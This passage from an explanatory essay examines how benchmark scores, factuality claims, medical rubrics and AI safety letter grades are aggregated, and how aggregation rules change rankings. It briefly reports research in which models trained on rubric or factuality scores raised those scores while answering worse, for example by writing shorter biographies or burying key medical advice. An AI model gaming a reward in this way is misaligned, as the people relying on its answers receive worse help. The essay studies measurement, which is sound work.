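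To test this on real data, Lin and Lin collected 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. These scores cover only 10.3% of the possible pairs of model configuration and benchmark. To place all the scores on one ability scale, they fitted a response curve to each benchmark, much as Epoch AI does for its capabilities index. Then they added four exact copies of a benchmark, recalculated the ranking, and counted how many places the models moved. Over eight such trials, models moved 1.95 places on average with equal weights and 0.63 with shared weights. When they also reworded the copies' descriptions, the average with shared weights was 0.96. Some models moved much further, including at least one that moved 44 places even though the copies were exact.

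The advantage disappears when few models have scores on the copies. The table shows the average number of places moved. Coverage is the share of models scored on the original benchmark that were also scored on its copies.

| Coverage | Equal weights | Shared weights | Shared weights, calculated per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.95 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| 75% | 1.61 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
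| 25% | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.15 |

When a benchmark has four copies, each of the five entries gets a fifth of the original weight. A model with reported scores on all five still has the full weight in total, but if it has a score only on the original, that score gets a fifth of the weight and its other tests count for more. Lin and Lin solved this by calculating similarity separately for each model, using only the benchmarks for which it has reported scores. An entry then gets the full weight if it is the only one of the five with a score for that model, and a fifth if all five have scores. Missing scores are common in practice. For pairs of benchmarks with the most similar descriptions, typically only 36% of the models with a reported score on one also have a reported score on the other.

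The case for sharing weight is that it keeps rankings stable when benchmarks are listed more than once, but there is little sign that it improves predictions. Lin and Lin also withheld groups of benchmarks and checked how well the ranking from the rest predicted the order of models on them. In their stricter comparison, the average correlation was 0.839 with shared weights and 0.840 with equal weights. Using ten hand-picked benchmarks instead of all available ones made a larger difference, lowering the correlation to 0.804 under both rules. Descriptions are also an imperfect guide to overlap. In a check on BIG-bench tasks, the language model's comparison was worse than a simple count of character sequences at finding tasks with shared inputs.

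### Missing scores and uneven task mixes

The easiest way to handle missing scores is to average the scores that exist. There's AI For That's *AI model leaderboard* does this over eight benchmarks, with the following result for two models.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench | MMMU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Think | 84.6 | 93.3 | – | 79.4 | – | 85.8 |
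| GPT 5.1 | 88.1 | 94.6 | 74.9 | – | 84.2 | 85.5 |

GPT 5.1 scores higher than Grok on both benchmarks they share, but it ranks lower because its average includes a 74.9 on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test for which Grok has no score. Without that result, GPT 5.1's average would be 89.0.

The same kind of reversal can occur within a single test if models attempt different mixes of tasks. Suppose X and Y each attempt 100 tasks.

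| Model | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 81 of 90 (90%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 83 of 100 (83%) |
| Y | 10 of 10 (100%) | 27 of 90 (30%) | 37 of 100 (37%) |

Y is better than X at both easy and hard tasks, yet its total is less than half of X's. This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which pooling groups reverses a difference that holds within every group. The pooled percentages weight easy tasks at 90% for X and 10% for Y. If both models had the same mix of tasks, Y would lead by ten points whatever the mix, for example by 65% to 55% with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. An assessor could easily run into this problem with data from everyday use, because people may send their hardest tasks to the model they trust most.

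Filling the gaps also causes problems. Suppose the developer of model C doesn't publish its score of 50 on test 1. C averages 65.3 and comes last when all three scores are counted, but averages 73 and comes first when only the other two are. It also comes first if the gap is filled with the average of A's and B's scores on test 1, which gives C 74.7, or with the lower of those scores, which gives it 70.7. Entering zero gives C 48.7, which removes the reward for hiding a bad result but also penalizes developers with innocent gaps, such as the maker of a text-only model who skips an image test.

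Comparing two models only on the tests they share is fairer, but each pair may share different tests, so A could beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Response curves are another option, since they account for the difficulty of each test.

Curves don't solve selective reporting, however. Developers usually choose which results to publish, and they have a reason to leave out embarrassing ones. Lin and Lin simulated this by removing three quarters of the scores from a nearly complete table of 30 model configurations on BIG-bench. Models moved an average of 3.7 places from their rank in the full table when scores were removed at random, 5.0 places when the removal strongly favoured keeping high scores, and 6.6 when it favoured keeping low ones. The rankings also became worse at predicting other tasks, with similar losses under equal and shared weights. Outsiders can't see the scores that real developers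 withhold, so they don't know how much these omissions distort the results. An assessor can still show the range of possible results. If C's missing score could be anything from 0 to 100, its average lies between 48.7 and 82.0, and its rank is undetermined.

### Version changes of the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis runs the tests in its Intelligence Index itself, so developers can't leave out bad results. But the firm changed the index repeatedly in 2026 and recalculated existing models' scores each time. These recalculations provide a natural experiment in how changing the rule affects the scores of the same models.

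The next table relies mainly on the firm's own announcements. The scores from before the change to version 4.0 come from Aigazine, and those from after it come from a news report by The Decoder. The scores just before version 4.1 come from *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), lmlearning.cn's copy of the firm's table. Version 4.3 replaced version 4.2 within weeks, so the table treats them together.

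| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 to 4.0 (January) | GPT-5.2 | 73 | 50 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 49 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 48 |
| 4.0 to 4.1 (June) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 | 56 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 46 |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 44 |
| | Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 |
| | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 54 | 42 |
| 4.1 to 4.3 (September) | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 |
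| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 |
| | Kimi K3 | 57 | 44 |
| 4.3 to 5.0 (October) | GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |
| | GLM-5.3 | 44 | 32 |

Version 4.0 moved Gemini 3 Pro from joint first to third. Version 4.1 moved DeepSeek V4 Pro ahead of two models that had been two points above it, and widened the gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from four points to ten. Kimi K3 was three points behind Claude Fable 5 when Artificial Analysis (2026) compared their costs in July, and six points behind in September. When Artificial Analysis upgraded only its graders and one dataset in August, most models moved by less than a point.

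Most of these updates changed tests and weights together. According to Artificial Analysis's version history, version 4.0 replaced three tests and introduced four equally weighted categories. Version 4.1 upgraded three tests, removed one, and raised the weight of agent tasks from 25% to 34%. Version 4.2 added two tests, removed one, and cut the weight of GDPval-AA, the most heavily weighted test in version 4.1, from 20% to 10%. The published totals alone don't show how much of the change in scores came from the new weights.

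Version 4.3 is a cleaner case, in which Artificial Analysis replaced two tests with harder or broader ones and gave each new test the weight of the one it replaced. Claude Fable 5.1 had led the index alone, but in the new version it tied with GPT-6 Astra at 53, and Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol grew from four points to six. Astra scores 7.1 percentage points higher than Fable 5.1 on the new Terminal-Bench 4.0. That test has a weight of 10%, so it alone gives Astra an advantage of 0.7 index points.

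Version 5.0 is nearly another such case. It gave 30% of the weight to two new tests and replaced or revised several others. Among the tests it kept, only GDP.pdf, the test on long documents, changed weight, from 10% to 5%. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3 grew from 9 points to 25; 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, gives GLM-5.3 a new score of 32. Halving the weight of GDP.pdf can only have narrowed the gap, by at most 1.7 points, because Astra led that test with about 33%. Apart from small changes in how the firm fits its Elo ratings, the widening must therefore come from the new and revised tests. *BenchScope* likewise concludes that the choice of tests matters more than the weights.

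The firm gives two main reasons for replacing tests. The first is saturation, meaning that the leading models all score about the same. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, in June and GPQA Diamond in September because they no longer separated the leading models well enough. A saturated test keeps its nominal weight but has almost no effective weight among those models. If they all score between 92 and 94 on a test that counts for 10%, it separates them by at most 0.2 index points. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has the same nominal weight, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol differ by 19.2 percentage points, or 1.9 index points. Replacing a saturated test can therefore greatly increase the influence of whatever the new test measures, even if the published weights don't change.

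This makes sense for an index meant to distinguish the best models. But the old result was more useful to a buyer who mostly needs the skill that the saturated test measures, because it showed that any of the leading models would be good enough.

The second reason is resistance to gaming, since developers can't train on questions or answers they have never seen. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the share of the index based on private test sets or hidden answers from 20% to 40%. Version 4.3 raised it to 45%, and version 5.0 to 60%. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5.0, it reported that the gap between the best model and the best one with open weights had widened from 3 points to 12. The gap may have widened because developers of open models had tuned them more closely to public tests, or because the new tests are harder and differ more from what these models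 do well. We can't tell which from the version change, because it made the index more private and harder at the same time. The figure of 12 also depends on the firm's decision to count Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46 points, as an open model although its weights were not yet available. Among models with released weights, the best score was 32, so the gap was 26.

Each new version also leaves some models without scores. On November 2, six days after the launch of version 5.0, Raschka checked the 87 models in his gallery that have a page on the firm's site and found totals for only 15. He records the others as not available and keeps their version 4.3.2 scores in a separate field, since a difference between versions may come from the tests rather than the models. In January, for example, the top score fell from 73 to 50 although no model had become worse. Artificial Analysis launched a separate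 Progress Index alongside version 5.0, meant to track capability over time on one continuous scale.

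## Grading an answer by its separate claims or criteria

Many tests in these indexes require long answers, and the grade for a single answer is often a composite too. The assessor splits the answer into small claims, or writes a list of criteria (a *rubric*), and has a person or a model judge each item. The grade is the share of items that pass or a weighted sum of them. The legal and document tests described earlier require every criterion to pass, but most factuality scores and medical rubrics let good items make up for bad ones.

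The claim-by-claim method became popular with *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked language models for biographies of 183 people and split each biography into *atomic facts*, short sentences with one piece of information each. Annotators then checked every fact against Wikipedia. For an answer y with the list of facts A, the score is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathbb{1}[\text{the source supports } a]$$

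A model's score is the average over all the prompts it answers. ChatGPT got 58.3%, and the search-based PerplexityAI got 71.5%. Judging whole sentences would have been too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Checking by hand cost $4 per biography, so the researchers built automatic checkers. The best of these came within two percentage points of the human score for each model.

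The formula weights every fact equally and does not account for how the facts are connected. Min and colleagues warn that it may not suit writing that deceives by implication.

### What a list of claims leaves out

Suppose that the following events happened in a town, in this order:

1. The water plant failed an inspection.
2. The mayor dismissed the plant's director.
3. The director criticised the mayor in a newspaper interview.
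4. The mayor lost the election.

A model writes: "The director of the water plant criticised the mayor in a newspaper interview, so the mayor dismissed him. The plant failed an inspection. The mayor lost the election." This gives a false cause for the dismissal and suggests that the plant got worse without its director. But all four events happened, and an assessor who checks each one separately, without the word "so", will score the account 100%. Removing "so" would make the false claim less explicit, but most readers would still draw the same conclusion.

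Grading by separate criteria also loses an answer's emphasis. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical rubrics, describes an answer to an emergency in which the advice to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters. That answer would still meet a criterion that only requires the advice to be present.

The share of true claims doesn't reflect omissions. In an example from Min and colleagues, a biography of Mary I of England accurately describes her exclusion from the succession but never explains how she got back into it. A model can even raise its score by saying less. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained a small Llama model with five methods meant to make it more accurate. After retraining with one of them, FAITH, the model wrote biographies of only about a sentence, and 37.4% of its claims had support, compared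 with 35.1% before retraining. On a set of general questions, many of the FAITH model's answers contained no checkable claim. Its score on these questions is 10.1% if those answers count as zero and 78.1% if they are left out.

The usual correction is to combine precision, the share of claims that are supported, with a measure of recall, such as the number of supported claims divided by a target number and capped at 1. When Amatya and colleagues did this and excluded irrelevant claims, FAITH's score on biographies fell to 3.6%, compared with 32.5% for the untrained model. Their target was the median number of claims made by a group of models, and changing the group moved the score of identical answers by more than ten points. A model's result therefore depends on which other models are in the comparison, as it does with a win rate. Counting claims also doesn't show which facts are missing.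 *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead collects reference facts from documents about the question and measures how many of the important ones an answer covers.

### True facts about the wrong person

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) studies biographies that combine facts about different people with the same name. For example, a Llama model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to an American football figure. Wikipedia supports each fact, so the paragraph scores 100%, although no single real person matches it.

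To see how common this is, the researchers collected 500 names, each shared by several people, gave language models five Wikipedia passages for each name, and asked for a biography. They also changed the scoring rule so that annotators had to check all the facts a reader would take to be about one person against a single person's page. Annotators scored 100 paragraphs from each of three models under both rules.

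| Model | Each fact checked separately | Each group checked against one person |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama beat Tulu under the first rule and lost to it under the second. Llama was better at copying sentences from the passages, while Tulu was better at telling the people apart. The fall in scores is more certain than the reversal, because an automatic version of the test scored Tulu higher under both rules on the same paragraphs.

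These models are old, but newer results also depend heavily on the source used for checking. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's own Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote at length, and their ranking changed. Merged identities may explain some of this, but true details that the article omits also count as unsupported.

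### False stories made of true events

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tests the problem of order directly. Its benchmark, MontageLie, has 1,303 items based on novels and television scripts. For each item, a language model broke an accurate summary into events, a program shuffled the events, and the model wrote them up as if they had happened in the new order. Each summary has four false versions, ranging from one that is heavily shuffled to one in which only 5–15% of event pairs changed order. People checked a sample and found that, at every level, at least 98% of the false versions kept the original events intact and at least 96% differed in meaning from the original.

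The evaluators scored each summary against the source text. The researchers measured success as the chance that a true summary gets a higher score than a false one, so guessing gives 50%. The next table compares three methods, all using GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | All levels | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.5% | 49.7% |
| One judgement of the whole text | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| DoveScore (facts and order) | 65.3% | 57.9% |

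Checking the facts one by one was no better than guessing. Current models would probably do much better than GPT-4o-mini at judging the whole text, but a better model would help FActScore less, because splitting the text loses most of the information about order.

Zheng and colleagues' DoveScore multiplies the share of events that are correct by the share of event pairs in the right order, then averages the result with a separate score for descriptive facts. The account of the mayor reverses three of the six pairs, so it would get 50% instead of 100%. An account that swapped only the dismissal and the interview would get 83%, even though the mayor would still appear to have punished a critic. The formula gives every reversal equal weight, although readers care mostly about the ones that change who is to blame.

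### How finely to split

If an answer makes three true claims and one false one, it scores 75%. If the assessor splits each true claim into three and leaves the false one whole, nine of the ten claims are true and the same answer scores 90%. Splitting only the false claim can lower the score, but often most of its parts are true. For example, "She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1998" may be wrong only about the year. In the dataset of real-world claims used in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), 20.3% of the original claims are false, but only 8.3% of the smaller claims split from them are.

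Padding has the same effect as finer splitting, since adding six trivial but true claims to the original four also gives 90%. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in roughly two fifths of the biographies from models that answered at length. Removing these claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general questions. The true effect is probably smaller, because a model chose which claims to remove, and only 55% of those were irrelevant.

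There is no standard for how finely to split an answer into claims. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that FActScore results depend on the splitting method and that a higher score doesn't mean the splitting was better. With one method, the original text supported only 86% of the resulting claims, so the splitting itself had introduced errors. The paper recommends discarding the unsupported claims before scoring. In *DnDScore* (2024), rewriting claims so that they make sense alone, for example by replacing a pronoun with a name, changed 19% of the verdicts, mostly from false to true. Results can also vary when the same program splits the same text again. When Amatya and colleagues ran theirs twice, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers, which is a reason to distrust small differences between models.

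### When splitting improves verification

Splitting can also make the individual verdicts more or less accurate. A checker given a long claim whole may find evidence for half of it and accept the rest. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found this error repeatedly where a compound claim had not been properly split. But splitting can remove context that the checker needs. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a splitter that must preserve names and reporting verbs, so that "the minister said taxes had fallen" doesn't turn into "taxes had fallen". This splitter outperformed FActScore-style splitting on five datasets, by between 1 and 22 percentage points.

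*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* reports that splitting a claim into parts helps when the checker has evidence matched to each part and judges the parts reliably. When the evidence is vaguer or the checker makes more errors, splitting can make no difference or make the results worse. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) also reports that the benefits vary between checking models.

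If one "false" is enough to reject a claim, errors in the parts add up as they do in all-pass scoring. A checker that is right about each of three parts 90% of the time, with independent errors, accepts only 73% of true claims. A majority vote would accept more of them, but it would also accept a claim with one false part out of three. *CREDENCE* describes each rule in a different passage, and the two rules give opposite verdicts on such a claim.

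### Points for merits and penalties for errors

A rubric can give the important items more weight. The best-known medical example is OpenAI's HealthBench. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a Chinese medical benchmark, describes it as 5,000 conversations with 48,562 criteria, written by 262 physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful or inaccurate content. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the rubrics to grade Google's AI-written search summaries, and about 30% of the 41,180 criteria it applied described content to avoid. If w is the number of points for a criterion and s is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

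$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Suppose someone asks about sudden chest pain. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the person to call an ambulance and 5 for each of eight useful details, and subtracts 10 for advising them to wait until morning. The maximum is 50. An answer that recommends an ambulance and gives three of the details scores 25, or 50%. An answer that recommends waiting but gives all eight details scores 40 − 10 = 30, or 60%, even though following its advice could kill the person.

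Many rules also *clip* the score, raising negative results to zero. An answer with one useful detail and the dangerous advice would score −10%, but clipping raises that to zero, the same as a blank answer. A model's average can also depend on when the assessor clips. If the model's other answer scores 100%, its average is 50% if the assessor clips each answer before averaging, but 45% if the assessor clips only the average.

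*ClinConsensus* gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria. This rule excludes very thin answers, but a long answer can still pass the threshold without the one piece of advice that matters.

The consequences are worse when developers train a model on such a score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a small Qwen model on medical rubrics and varied the rule for combining the verdicts. It then scored the model on HealthBench's ordinary criteria and on a separate set, agreed on by physicians, that checks whether the answer gets the main decision right.

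| Training reward | Ordinary criteria | Main decision |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Credit only for complete groups of criteria | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One judgement of the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

All three kinds of training used identically worded criteria. Under the weighted sum, naming another relevant item in an answer raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Changing the rule recovered about a third of the loss on the main decision, so additive scoring of separate criteria was an important cause but probably not the only one. Shorter answers and different weights didn't help much. A language model, not clinicians, graded the answers. The damage also varied by field, and in creative and other writing, training on the weighted sum improved both kinds of score.

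### How much better weights help

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, illustrate the problem with a question about the capital of France. With equal weights, a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing scores higher than the plain answer "Paris". They had a language model compare the criteria two at a time and calculated weights from its choices. On six benchmarks, this raised agreement with the preferred answer by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points over equal weights. They chose some settings separately for each benchmark, which may have inflated the gain. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) found no consistent improvement from changing the weights once the criteria were fixed.

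The gains are modest on average, but equal weights can hide errors on the claims that matter most. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had six language models check 1,913 claims about misleading information from Japanese social media. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones, and the overall scores hid this difference.

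GAMUT, a benchmark from Meta, weights content by importance and penalizes falsehoods more heavily than omissions. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) assigns 60% of the score to essential content, 30% to valuable content and 10% to background. Within each tier, an answer gets one point for meeting a check, half a point for partly meeting it, nothing for an omission and −2 for a contradiction. Each contradiction also counts as two checks in the denominator.

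Suppose an answer passes every check except the one for one of six essential facts. If it omits that fact, it scores 90%. If it contradicts the fact, its score on the essential tier falls to (5 − 2)/(5 + 2), or 43%, and its total score falls to 66%, which is still higher than the best model's average of 58.7%.

The penalty for contradictions affects the ranking of real models. Gemini 2.5 Pro meets 52.1% of the checks and Claude Opus 4.8 meets 45.3%, but Claude scores higher, 53.1 to 51.8, because it contradicts 2.6% of the checks and Gemini contradicts 5.9%. If contradictions were penalized no more than omissions, Gemini would lead by about 58% to 52% on all the checks pooled.

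### Keeping the list and judging the whole

The strongest reason to keep claims separate is that graders tend to agree more on small yes-or-no questions than on a single overall grade. In the original FActScore study, two annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on the model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the same GAMUT answers, they ranked 14 models in the same order, with scores at most 1.8 points apart. But the two annotators in the study by Amatya and colleagues agreed on only 78% of claims. Physicians also disagree about single HealthBench criteria, and the statistical model in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) leaves 81.8% of the variation in their verdicts unexplained.

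Separate verdicts also help diagnose how a model fails. In GAMUT's results, for example, the weakest models fail mostly by leaving things out and less often by making false statements.

Some properties of the whole answer can be added to the list as separate items. Chen and colleagues found that 98% of GAMUT's questions need more than isolated facts, so their rubrics include items such as "mentions at least two of the following", checks on the order of steps where order matters, and sometimes a check on the overall pattern the facts should convey. This works when the rubric's author knows in advance which connections matter. An answer can still give a false picture in ways nobody listed, so someone also needs to read the complete answer and judge whether it leaves a true impression.

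If the assessor adds that judgement to the average as one more item, the account of the mayor will fail it and still score four out of five, or 80%. The assessor can instead report the judgement next to the claim score, or cap the grade of any answer that fails it. A cap makes the grade depend heavily on a judgement that the evidence from MontageLie suggests is unreliable, so reporting the two results separately seems safer until assessors have tested current models on the task.

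## Turning scores into letter grades and risk ratings

Many assessments end with a letter, a colour or a word like "high" instead of a number. Each label covers a *band*, a range of scores that the assessor treats as equal. Banding discards even large differences within a band, and it turns a tiny difference across a cutoff into a whole grade.

In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, for example, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 2.31 points, a C+. In the July 2026 edition, OpenAI received 2.28 points and a C with a downward arrow. The institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer between the editions, and either change could easily account for the 0.03-point difference. A drop from 2.69 to 2.30 would have been thirteen times as large, but OpenAI would have kept its C+.

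### How the AI Safety Index rounds its grades

The Future of Life Institute assigns 2.7 points to a B-, 2.3 to a C+, 2.0 to a C and so on, down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. Averages usually lie between these values, so the institute has to round them. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the scorecard but a C+ in the text of the same report. Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+ although it is much closer to a B-, which suggests that the institute rounds down. The domain grades also fit rounding down, because if the institute had rounded them to the nearest letter, Meta's six letters would allow an overall score of at most 1.26, and its published score is 1.32.

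The next table gives the published results, followed by three columns of calculations that are not the institute's. The first rounds the published score to the nearest letter, the second averages the six published domain letters, and the third takes the lowest of those letters.

| Company | Published score | Published grade | Nearest letter | Average of domain letters | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
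| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | 2.55 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | 2.10 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | 1.95 | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | 1.05 | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | 0.57 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D | 0.68 | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | 0.45 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | 0.23 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | 0.12 | F |

Two of the institute's main findings are that no company scored above a C+ and that three companies failed. If the institute rounded the same scores to the nearest letter instead of down, Anthropic would get a B- and only Mistral would fail. Rounding down is especially harsh at the bottom, where an F covers everything below 0.7, while the other bands are only 0.3 or 0.4 points wide.

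### Averaging letters instead of scores

The institute avoids much of the loss because it seems to keep the decimals until the end. But the report gives the domain results as letters, so a reader who wants to weight the six domains differently has to start from scores that have already lost their decimals.

Even with the institute's equal weights, calculating from the letter grades lowers every company's score by 0.06 to 0.31 points. Averaging can't cancel these errors because they all go in the same direction. If the reader then rounds the new averages down, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud drop below 0.7, so five companies fail instead of three.

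The loss grows with each round of banding. Suppose a company scores 2.69 in four domains and 1.69 in the other two. Its average is 2.36, a C+. Rounding each domain score down to a letter grade first gives four C+ grades and two D+ grades, which average 1.97, so the company gets a C-, two grade steps lower, from the same scores.

Early banding can also reverse a ranking. Z.ai has a higher published total than Alibaba Cloud, but Alibaba leads by 0.68 to 0.57 when we average the letters. The two companies have the same letter in five domains, and in Governance and Accountability Alibaba has a D- and Z.ai an F. That difference counts as 0.7 points, but the underlying scores could be as close as 0.70 and 0.69. Z.ai must have scored higher than Alibaba in at least one of the domains where they have the same letter.

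The published order of these two companies is hardly reliable either. If one of three reviewers in a domain had given Z.ai a D+ instead of a D, Z.ai's overall score would be 0.017 points higher, which is more than the gap of about 0.01 between the companies. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed, and it seems best to treat the two companies as tied.

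The order at the top is much firmer, because no choice of domain weights can reverse it as long as the calculation uses the letters. Anthropic's letter is at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain, OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is higher than Meta's. The institute says OpenAI leads in one domain, Risk Assessment, but the letters don't show this because both OpenAI and Anthropic have a C+ there.

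### Grading by the worst domain

An assessor who thinks openness about incidents can't make up for the lack of a plan to control dangerous systems could grade each company by its worst domain. Under that rule, Anthropic and OpenAI tie at D+, Google DeepMind gets a D, and the other six companies get an F.

Each of the nine companies has its lowest grade, or one of its lowest, in Existential Safety, which covers strategies and research for controlling future AI systems. The rule therefore gives every company its Existential Safety grade, which depends on only four of the 37 indicators. Meta has a D- or better in the other five domains and still ties with Mistral, which has only one grade above an F. The tie between Anthropic and OpenAI may also result from banding, since a D+ covers scores from 1.3 up to 1.7.

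Both rules start from the same reviewer judgements. Switching to the minimum affects Meta most, moving it from fourth place to a six-way tie for last. The recalculation doesn't show which company is safer or that the institute should have used the minimum.

Since not every reviewer graded every domain, the worst-domain rule is also more sensitive to who graded what. If the stricter reviewers graded Existential Safety, every company's score there would be lower. The order of companies within the domain might not change, but the domain would look weaker than the others, and that weakness is another of the index's main findings. The institute tries to prevent this by defining grades in words. In Current Harms, for example, a C stands for "Occasional moderate failures; reasonable robustness; serious harms mostly controlled," but two reviewers could still disagree about what counts as occasional.

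### Objections to the index

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Mistral, which came last, complained that the index penalizes open-source developers. Mistral publishes its models' weights, so businesses that use the models can add the safety controls they need.

This is partly true. One indicator asks whether a provider prevents fine-tuning (further training by users) from disabling a model's safeguards, which is much harder for a company that has released its model's weights. But that indicator is only one of nine in Current Harms. Leaving out the whole domain would make Mistral's letter grades identical to DeepSeek's, and both companies would still be behind the other seven. Mistral's low grade also reflects things that have little to do with open weights, such as its lack of a published safety framework.

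Axios notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks and that several reviewers share its concerns. A less worried panel would probably have given higher grades, but the ranking might have been the same.

The Future of Life Institute also acknowledges that it relies mostly on public information and can't verify companies' claims. This makes it hard to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that has good practices but discloses little about them. The institute also describes a tension between letting experts weight the indicators as they see fit and keeping the grades consistent. The domains count equally, but the weight of each indicator within a domain depends on the reviewer. If reviewers weighted every indicator in a domain equally, each of the four governance indicators would make up 4.2% of the overall score, and each of the ten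 information-sharing indicators 1.7%. Readers can't tell from the final letter which weights the reviewers actually used.

### SaferAI's fixed weights

The nonprofit SaferAI, by contrast, fixes every weight in advance. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. They used 65 weighted criteria, grouped into four equally weighted dimensions. The next table lists the five companies that also appear in the AI Safety Index.

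| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | SaferAI total | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% | 2.01 |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% | 0.65 |

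The two scorecards agree except on Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to their looking only at written commitments, while other ratings also consider factors such as safety research and the reports that accompany new models. Meta's framework gives more detail on concrete threat scenarios and on monitoring released models. Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary", which earn less credit than firm promises.

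Scope can't be the whole explanation. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own Safety Frameworks domain, but leaves the grading to its reviewers. The reviewers still graded Google DeepMind above Meta, C+ to D+ in the institute's December 2025 edition and C to C- in July 2026. They can choose their own weights and judge how good a process is, whereas SaferAI's criteria cover only whether a framework describes the process.

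Meta's lead in SaferAI's own figures also depends on the weights. If the weight of risk treatment rose from 25% to 35% and the other dimensions shared the rest equally, Google DeepMind would overtake Meta. OpenAI would overtake Anthropic if governance counted for 19%. Nobody has shown that safety depends equally on the four dimensions, so these weights are almost as defensible as the published ones.

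A single scoring decision could have a similar effect. SaferAI's scorers choose from seven levels for each criterion: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A scoresheet built on SaferAI's criteria, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in July, gives the weights for risk identification. The criterion on how well a framework covers the known risks carries 5% of the overall score, because it makes up half of a category worth 40% of this dimension. Moving a company from "partially addressed" (25%) to "moderately addressed" (50%) on this criterion therefore adds 1.25 points to its total. Meta leads Google DeepMind by about one point. Stelling and colleagues admit that the boundary between these two levels is not always sharp, and they publish their reasons for every score so that readers can disagree.

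They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24%. The scores date from late 2025. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that they assessed, and SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

### Risk matrices

People who rate individual risks often use a *risk matrix*, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. The assessor chooses a band on each side, and the cell where they meet gives the rating, usually a colour from green to red. The method therefore requires assessors to put likelihood and severity into bands before combining them.

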